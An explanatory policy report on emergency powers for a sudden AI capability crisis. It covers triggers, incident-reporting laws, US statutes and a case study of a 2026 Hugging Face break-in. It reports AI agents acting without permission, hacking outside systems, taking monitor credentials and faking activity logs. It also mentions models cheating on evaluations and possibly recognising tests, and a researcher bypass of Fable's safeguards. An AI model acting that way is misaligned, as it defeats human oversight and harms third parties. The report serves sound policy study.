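# Emergency powers for a sudden AI capability crisis, and how to limit them

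## What a sudden AI capability crisis is and why governments would plan for one

A sudden AI capability crisis is an emergency that begins when artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain a dangerous ability, or become far more capable in general, faster than a legislature can respond. Governments prepare for wars, epidemics and floods by passing laws that give officials more authority in an emergency, deciding who will take charge, and rehearsing. Some researchers, lawyers and AI companies now want similar preparations for AI. But officials have often kept extraordinary powers after a crisis ended, and these proposals carry the same risk.

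A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI systems can do that is too large and fast for ordinary lawmaking to keep up with. The same advance might therefore be a jump for a parliament that needs three years to pass a statute but not for one that can pass it in a week. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

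### Three crises a government might face

Suppose a company's engineers discover, while testing an unreleased model, that it can design a dangerous virus or break into well-defended networks. Rules that apply when a product reaches the market would not yet cover it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that companies use their most capable research systems internally first, and that outsiders might see little of this. Current reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or do not specify what companies must report. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They also argue that delay would do more harm in biology than in computing. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads,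 while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one recipient at a time.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, could also do things their operators never asked for. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 did so when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable agents might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that people would struggle to contain. A government would then have to find out quickly which machines to switch off, who owns them and which country's law covers them.

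One actor could also pull decisively ahead of the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might use AI to make that lead overwhelming, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten it or attack first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a scenario in which the US government races to establish unilateral control over AI development. It rates the scenario's risk of misuse by outsiders as low, and its risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in (an arrangement that is very hard or impossible to reverse) as high. The actor could equally be a company, or a faction inside a government with secret access to the best models. This kind of crisis is hard to plan for because the people who hold the emergency powers may be causing it.

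### The speed of AI and the speed of law

The most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and runs AI models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. In a two-hour horizon, the two hours indicate how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

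METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the same update, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

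The European Union's AI Act took a little over 39 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Halfway through, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft lacked. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon would double nearly eleven times in 39 months, increasing by a factor of almost two thousand. This calculation illustrates how much AI capabilities could change while legislators debate a law, though it is not a forecast.

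Legislatures can go much faster after a shock. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened American surveillance and investigative powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, a law of more than 300 pages, in six days. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about a third in 45 days and by 4% in six. A frightened parliament can therefore keep up with AI, and the common claim that law cannot is too strong. But legislators moving this fast have too little time to read what they are passing, which is at least as strong a reason to prepare in advance as speed is.

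The estimated doubling time of 3.6 months is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran an earlier METR analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

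The larger doubt is whether tidy benchmark tasks resemble real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was widening.

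This matters a good deal for forecasts of automated research, which requires judgment. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because models improve fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a computer system.

### Why the time to react could shrink

METR's trend is steady exponential growth. Chan and colleagues consider what happens if the growth rate itself rises. AI systems that do research well enlarge a company's research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. The group estimates that once models reach expert level at AI research, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ.

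Against this stands the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The paper's model puts both forces into one equation for software quality, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is research labour, λ measures how well extra labour turns into progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes a constant times A^(λ−β). Each improvement then brings the next one sooner if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, while progress fades if r is below 1.

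Averaging earlier estimates from three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. For a government, the spacing of the doublings matters more than the final pace. The first four would take a little over a year and the other five less than five months, with the last taking about two weeks. Officials who waited until the acceleration was unmistakable before drafting a law would be drafting it during the last five doublings.

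The group acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends well below 1 (one runs from 0.38 to 2.71), so there may be no explosion at all. The equation also omits shortages of computing power and data, as well as training runs that can last three months or more. The group judges that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, though newer systems are probably getting close.

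Some acceleration in AI development has already begun. METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders cannot narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

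Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare before an explosion starts, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once one was under way. They want emergency response plans for scenarios including labour-market shocks, geopolitical instability and loss of control. They also propose war games and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They acknowledge that events could be gentler, since AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, laboratory experiments and supply chains would still take time, and AI could speed up safety research too.

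### Standing powers and improvised ones

An *emergency power* is a legal authority that officials may use in an emergency but that is unavailable or restricted in normal times. Some emergency powers let officials close roads, requisition supplies or confine people to their homes without the usual vote or hearing. For AI, the obvious candidate is a *shutdown order*, a government order for a company to stop or restrict running, training or releasing an AI model.

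A legislature that writes an emergency power before a crisis can decide each part separately. It chooses the *trigger* (the event, measurement or finding that allows the power to be used), decides who makes the *declaration* that an emergency exists, lists what officials may then do, and sets an end date. During a crisis, the government usually drafts the text, and legislators have little time to bargain. Officials may also skip new legislation and interpret an old statute broadly enough to cover the new problem.

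Governments do not always use the emergency laws they write in advance. The limits in such a law constrain a government only if it cannot easily act under other laws instead. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days if Parliament does not approve them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, ministers relied on other statutes and on the new Coronavirus Act, most of which was set to last two years.

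### The case for preparing in advance

Advocates most often cite the speed of AI progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI was progressing "much faster than the policy process was built to handle", in a post that Public TV reproduced. He wants governments to have the power to block the release of unsafe models. Barnett and Scher go further and favour an international halt to frontier development. They argue that even people who reject a halt should want what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt on demand. That seems right, but the argument leaves out that a working switch also changes who can threaten whom.

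*Radical Optionality* relies on weaker assumptions, and LawAI, a legal research institute, also sets out its argument. It assumes a real possibility within ten years of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, deep uncertainty about what that AI will be able to do, and some government oversight in any case. It therefore argues for building government capacity that would be useful in a broad range of futures.

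Planning ahead also makes clear who may act. A company that receives conflicting instructions from two agencies will lose time finding out which one it must obey, and an official unsure of her authority may hesitate or overreach. Limits are easier to agree on before a crisis too. Legislators who do not know which party will be in office when the crisis comes have a selfish reason to write safeguards they would find adequate in opposition. That incentive weakens once the crisis arrives and the majority knows who will hold the power.

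### The case against

Using an existing power is easier than creating a new one. A minister who could never get parliament to pass a shutdown law over a minor scare, or to punish a hostile company, may be able to order the shutdown under a broad reading of a statute meant for catastrophes. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours.

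Plans may also fit the wrong crisis. A shutdown order suits an unreleased model on one company's computers, but it does little about agents that have already spread to other people's machines and nothing about a foreign military. A law also needs a definite trigger, and Chan and colleagues concede that even an intelligence explosion, the case they study most closely, still lacks a precise definition.

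In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such intervention on principle. Downes, a commentator who mostly disagrees with them, picks out three of their objections. Extraordinary interventions restrict activity because of expected harms, whereas ordinary law waits for demonstrable harms. They also limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of governance. Legislating in advance partly answers the last objection, since a parliament can debate a standing power at ordinary length, but it does not address the other two.

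### Those who expect gradual change

These objections reflect a different view of AI, which the two men set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They favor *resilience*, which means taking many modest measures that help society withstand harm from any source, together with work to reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

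Narayanan has not changed his mind in response to automated research. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, figures that Chan and colleagues also cite. Responding to Anthropic's chart in a September 2026 note, Narayanan argues that handing over tasks is several steps away from faster progress, and further still from an explosion. He observes that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while humans keep the loosely defined work in between, which would still determine the pace of progress.

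Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they call the median outcome, but emergency plans exist for outcomes far from the median. A city that expects no earthquake this year can still decide who may shut off the gas if one happens. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, makes the related point that Narayanan and Kapoor may well be closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but the question that matters is whether AI might prove more transformative than any technology before it. The legal and institutional safeguards needed for resilience can also take years to build, so they may not be ready in time. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people may be tempted to misuse a power to shut down companies, unlike a gas valve, so having that power creates a risk even in years when nothing happens.

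The two camps agree more on what to watch for. Narayanan thinks human involvement in research is essential to staying in control, and that control could break down under fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI runs the whole research process. He calls this a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power or harm. A government that took this advice would still have to recognise the closed loop, which would probably appear inside a company and out of public view.

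## Deciding that an emergency has begun

If a legislature takes Narayanan's advice and creates an emergency power for the moment when AI runs a company's whole research process, it has to specify how to tell when that moment has come. It could set a test, such as the share of research that AI completes without supervision. It could wait for the process to cause an accident, or it could let an official decide that the danger is serious and immediate. Legislators drafting shutdown bills have to choose among these three triggers or combine them.

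Early evidence of an emergency is usually weak. A government that acts on it may entrench a bad policy, but one that waits for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law.

### A measured capability

A capability threshold requires a test, a score that counts as dangerous, and a tester the government trusts. It is useful because it can work before anyone gets hurt. AI companies already use thresholds in their *if-then commitments*, which are voluntary promises to take a specific precaution if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. For instance, a company might promise that if a model can give a novice real help making a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until it has stronger safeguards.

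*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a promise settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when. That is valuable because governments often prepare for the wrong thing. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

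Companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Each company lists its own dangers, picks its own tests and decides what counts as "real help". Results also depend on how the company sets up the test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the computers running its evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An inspector checking a threshold would therefore need the model, the settings and the full test record, all of which the company controls.

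A company can stay below a threshold by testing less. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if only an assessment can trigger a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments. Models can also distort the results. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, which could inflate their scores. Scores that are too low are more dangerous. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a system that can tell when its developers are testing it, so they cannot rely on a reassuring result.

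Even if a test for an emergency is designed in good faith, parties can deadlock over where the threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it. Such disputes have blocked joint action in climate negotiations, and a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to start one.

### A harm that has already occurred

For an incident trigger, officials need evidence that something happened, that an AI system caused it, and that the damage was large enough to qualify. People can usually agree on these points more easily than on what a test score means, but the cause may still take time to establish. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not learn whose agent it was until several days later.

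A company can avoid setting off this trigger by describing an incident as an ordinary software fault, reporting one large event as several small ones, or making little effort to detect incidents. A rival or a foreign government could also stage an incident to get the company's model shut down.

The main weakness of waiting for harm is that the response can come too late. If the harm is the release of an engineered virus, switching off the model afterwards does little for the people already infected. But a lower threshold could produce too many emergencies. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is right, a government that treated every such episode as an emergency would have declared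 dozens of them over one company.

### An official's judgement

An official can act on scattered evidence, such as a worried call from an engineer or an intelligence report, and can respond to dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. The statute might require only reasonable grounds and a written explanation. This flexibility is also easy to abuse. An official who wants the power can describe almost any setback as an immediate danger, and one who is close to the company or fears blame for a serious mistake can always delay by asking for more evidence.

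Honest officials can also fail to recognise an emergency, because the early signs often look minor. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make a smaller judgment of this kind on 27 June 2026, when they traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. They could examine the company's systems directly, while a minister would have had to decide with much less information.

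### What companies must report

Governments learn about most of these events only if a company tells them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 15 days start at discovery in the statutory text reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, although a California State Assembly analysis of the bill counts them from the incident itself.

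In November 2026, an expert panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would still have 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require reports of critical safety incidents, which they define exactly as California does. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased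 risk of catastrophe. A company has to know a good deal about an incident before it can tell whether it meets these conditions, although the purpose of a report is to help people find out what happened.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty begins once a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes. It may therefore not cover unreleased models.

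California collects some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. Arnold and Llerena object to such limits because the federal government would lead the response to a national security threat and might never see what a state agency knows.

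Wasil and colleagues propose ways for officials to learn of an incident even if the company does not consider it reportable. They want officials to interview employees regularly and inspectors to work inside AI companies, as they do at nuclear plants. They also want a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. In one of their scenarios, some employees see the danger coming but do not know whom to call.

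### The Hugging Face incident as a test of detection

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these arrangements work in practice. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team at OpenAI | Saw an agent exchanging messages with others and going online without permission |
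| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | Found that someone had taken over an internal system, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
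| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security responders | Received a new alert, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies | Matched their evidence and connected the attack to OpenAI's agents |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI announced its role |

The victim of the attack detected it before OpenAI, the developer, did. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what was happening, although its staff had noticed something wrong on three occasions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance, though another team had seen message-board activity in May. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to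 respond sooner. It now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test, which amounts to an if-then commitment for its employees.

The authorities learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which could not tell them who was responsible. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had notified the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies.

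California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

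If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August under the present 15-day deadline, or on 22 July under the proposed 48-hour one. The company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either date. If the alert of 27 June counted as the discovery, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in, and the 48-hour deadline on 29 June, 12 days before the break-in began. The shorter deadline would have given officials a real warning only if the law also covered the early signs. Widening the definition of a reportable incident therefore looks more urgent than speeding up the reports.

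Even 48 hours is slow compared with the agents. Much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web. OpenAI owned the computers and needed nobody's permission to act. Its responders began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert on 19 July, but they were still finding and shutting down a stray version from the same family of models on 29 July.

It was also hard to establish the facts afterwards. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complains that the outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report as well as the independent one, and that every major AI company faces the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models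 hacked real systems during testing.

### How often an alarm would be right

The early signs in May do not necessarily mean that someone should have raised the alarm then, because a government that responds to every early sign will respond to a great many that no crisis follows. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many.

Suppose 1% of months contain a true crisis, and an alarm catches 90% of crises but also goes off in 5% of quiet months. In 10,000 months, the alarm would catch 90 of the 100 crises and go off in 495 of the 9,900 quiet months. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, would be right. Most warnings would be false even though the alarm is fairly accurate, because quiet months outnumber crises by 99 to one.

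Now suppose the government acts only if a second alarm, equally accurate and independent of the first, also goes off. Together, the two alarms would catch 81 crises and produce about 25 false alarms, so about 77% of the emergencies declared would be real. Requiring both alarms would prevent about 470 false emergencies but raise the number of missed crises from 10 to 19. That is worthwhile only if missing a crisis is less than about 52 times as bad as declaring a false emergency. Missing a crisis that might kill millions of people is probably worse than that.

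How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how often crises occur, which nobody knows. If one month in 1,000 contained a crisis, a single alarm would be right about 2% of the time, and two alarms together about 25%.

The 77% figure also assumes that the two alarms make mistakes independently. But two agencies might rely on the same company's data, run the same test or react to the same rumour. If half of the first alarm's false warnings also set off the second, about 248 false emergencies would get through instead of 25, and when both alarms went off they would be right only about a quarter of the time.

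Separate alarms can all miss the same crisis, particularly if the system they monitor can interfere with them. During the July incident, agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Two alarms that relied on those logs could have failed together.

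Evidence from organisations with separate systems is more useful. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection on 20 July because both had found the same compromised credentials in their investigations. A government could look for similar confirmation by comparing a developer's reports with those of cloud providers and victims.

A government can attach different powers to different alarms. One warning could be enough to send in inspectors or require a company to preserve its records, while a shutdown order would require confirmation from a second source. Arnold and Llerena recommend something similar for reporting, with broad triggers for light duties and narrow triggers for burdensome ones. But the second source may take days to report, so a government would still need a way to act on a single warning when the possible harm is very large and imminent.

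### Who should make the finding

A technical body, such as a government AI safety institute, is best placed to judge test results and security logs. Its staff can build experience between crises, and they have less to gain than a minister from declaring an emergency. But they may depend on AI companies for access and information, they may hope to work for those companies later, and voters cannot remove them if they get it wrong.

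A minister answers to the legislature, can decide within minutes, and can weigh things that engineers cannot, such as how a shutdown would affect hospitals that use the model. But the same person then decides whether an emergency exists and gains new powers if it does. This is most dangerous when a faction inside the government is causing the crisis.

A panel that includes scientists, security officials and people from outside the government is harder for any one interest to capture. It is also slower, and it may split on the cases that matter most. At the World Health Organization, for example, a committee of experts advises on whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and the director-general decides. In July 2022 the committee could not agree about mpox, and the director-general declared an emergency anyway.

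That arrangement separates finding the facts from using the power. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar division for the United States, in which a preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, who would then handle the matter. The separation gives a legislature or court a written finding to compare with what the minister did. It also makes a pretext harder to defend, since the minister would have to explain why the experts saw no emergency.

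Finding the facts and making the decision are not completely separate tasks. Whether a danger is "serious" depends partly on how much risk a society will accept, which is not a technical question. Experts who know that a finding will shut down a company may also overstate or understate it. A legislature can reduce both problems by asking the technical body for narrower findings, such as what the model did, how confident the investigators are and how soon harm could follow, and leaving the minister to decide whether those findings justify using the power.

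If the minister must always wait for a finding, a company can delay the response by withholding data, as California accuses OpenAI of doing in its investigation. But separating the finding from the minister's decision serves little purpose if the minister can always act without one. A reasonable compromise would let the minister act alone for a few days, after which the power would lapse unless the technical body had confirmed the basic facts. A company's refusal to hand over its records should not count in its favour when that body decides. Whichever agency leads the wider response, the technical body would need the right to enter a company and examine its systems before an emergency begins, because it could not learn how those systems work in a few days.

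## Powers governments already hold

The Defense Production Act, passed for the Korean War, already gives the American president a version of that right to enter a company and examine its records. But Congress has never passed a law for switching off a dangerous AI model, so a president in a crisis would have to piece together a response from statutes on war production, sanctions, exports and radio. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed these laws for LawAI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and concluded that they could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI. An order against one company is easier, and the Commerce Department issued one in June 2026.

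### What a declaration of emergency unlocks

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency, but the powers themselves are in other statutes. More than a hundred provisions of federal law become available only after a declaration. The president signs the declaration, specifies which provisions will be used, sends it to Congress and publishes it. Congress does not vote first. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed some declarations for decades. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

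The Act does not define an emergency, so a president could declare one over a test result or a rumour. The main constraint is the wording of whichever statute he then relies on. If AI agents escaped from a company's computers, he could sign the declaration within an hour, but his lawyers would need longer to find a dormant power that applies.

Two of the four laws that matter most for AI, the export control law and the Defense Production Act, require no public declaration of emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was more likely to use these two on AI than the emergency powers over communications. A government that relies on them also does not have to list the powers it is using or renew a declaration every year.

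### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency, the president can freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest and prohibit transactions involving it. The president could bar an American AI company from serving customers in a particular country, or freeze a foreign AI developer's American assets. Barring services has some precedent. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services.

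The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. An American model that goes wrong in an American data centre does not obviously qualify. The government could argue that foreign spies might steal the model, but that would be a strained reason for stopping Americans from using it.

The statute also bars the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films, with other countries, and a model's answers arguably fall under this exception. An existing emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873, would not help much either. It covers foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology, but its drafters had imports in mind, and an order to cut off foreign users concerns an export.

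### Defense production

On 5 December 2026 the Defense Production Act was in force and due to expire on 11 December. A stopgap funding law had extended it from 30 September, as shown in the bill text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that President Trump signed the law in early September. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) describes him using the Act in October.

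Congress has been extending the Defense Production Act a few months at a time. An earlier deadline fell on 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense records that the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone explains, agencies cannot issue new contracts that take priority over a company's other work. A president who faced a sudden jump in AI capability during a lapse would lack that power.

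The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what the Act allows while it is in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other customers. In a crisis, the president could require a cloud company to give government safety testers or a vaccine laboratory computing time before its other customers. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protects them from antitrust law. This protection could matter a good deal if several AI companies were willing to pause together but feared being sued for collusion.

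Title VII also contains section 705, which lets the government demand information and inspect premises and records. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on it to make developers report their training runs and safety tests. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that this stretched a law about the supply of tangible goods. Bullock and colleagues find the main objections to the order legally dubious, though they acknowledge that the Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the legal question open. The text of section 705 favours the government, since it covers studies of what an industry can do and does not limit them to factories.

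The Act much less clearly gives the president power to stop a model. Title I also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, so he might try to halt a training run by assigning its computers to someone else. He would first have to find that the computers were scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. He could make those findings more easily in a chip shortage than in a crisis caused by a model's capabilities. He also could not use the Act to seize the computers, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

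A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. The bill would also limit Title I priority orders to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That would remove the loophole for Title I, but a president could still regain the power to issue these orders in a day by declaring an emergency.

### Communications

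Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations or place them under a government department, with compensation for the owners. The same clause covers some electronic devices, which Bullock and colleagues think might include computers and servers, though they consider such a use unlikely.

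The wording gives good reason to doubt that the president's power to close devices covers data centres. The devices must emit radio waves and be capable of serving as a navigational aid beyond five miles, which describes a beacon far better than a data centre. Another clause lets him close or take over facilities for wire communication, which might cover a data centre's internet links, but it applies only in a state or threat of war involving the United States. Cutting the links would isolate a model without stopping it, and would also disconnect every hospital and bank that used the same building.

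### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model in any country. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

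The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's account, Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The order did not restrict American citizens' access, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to exclude foreigners was to exclude everyone. By midnight it had shut off both models worldwide.

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

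The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

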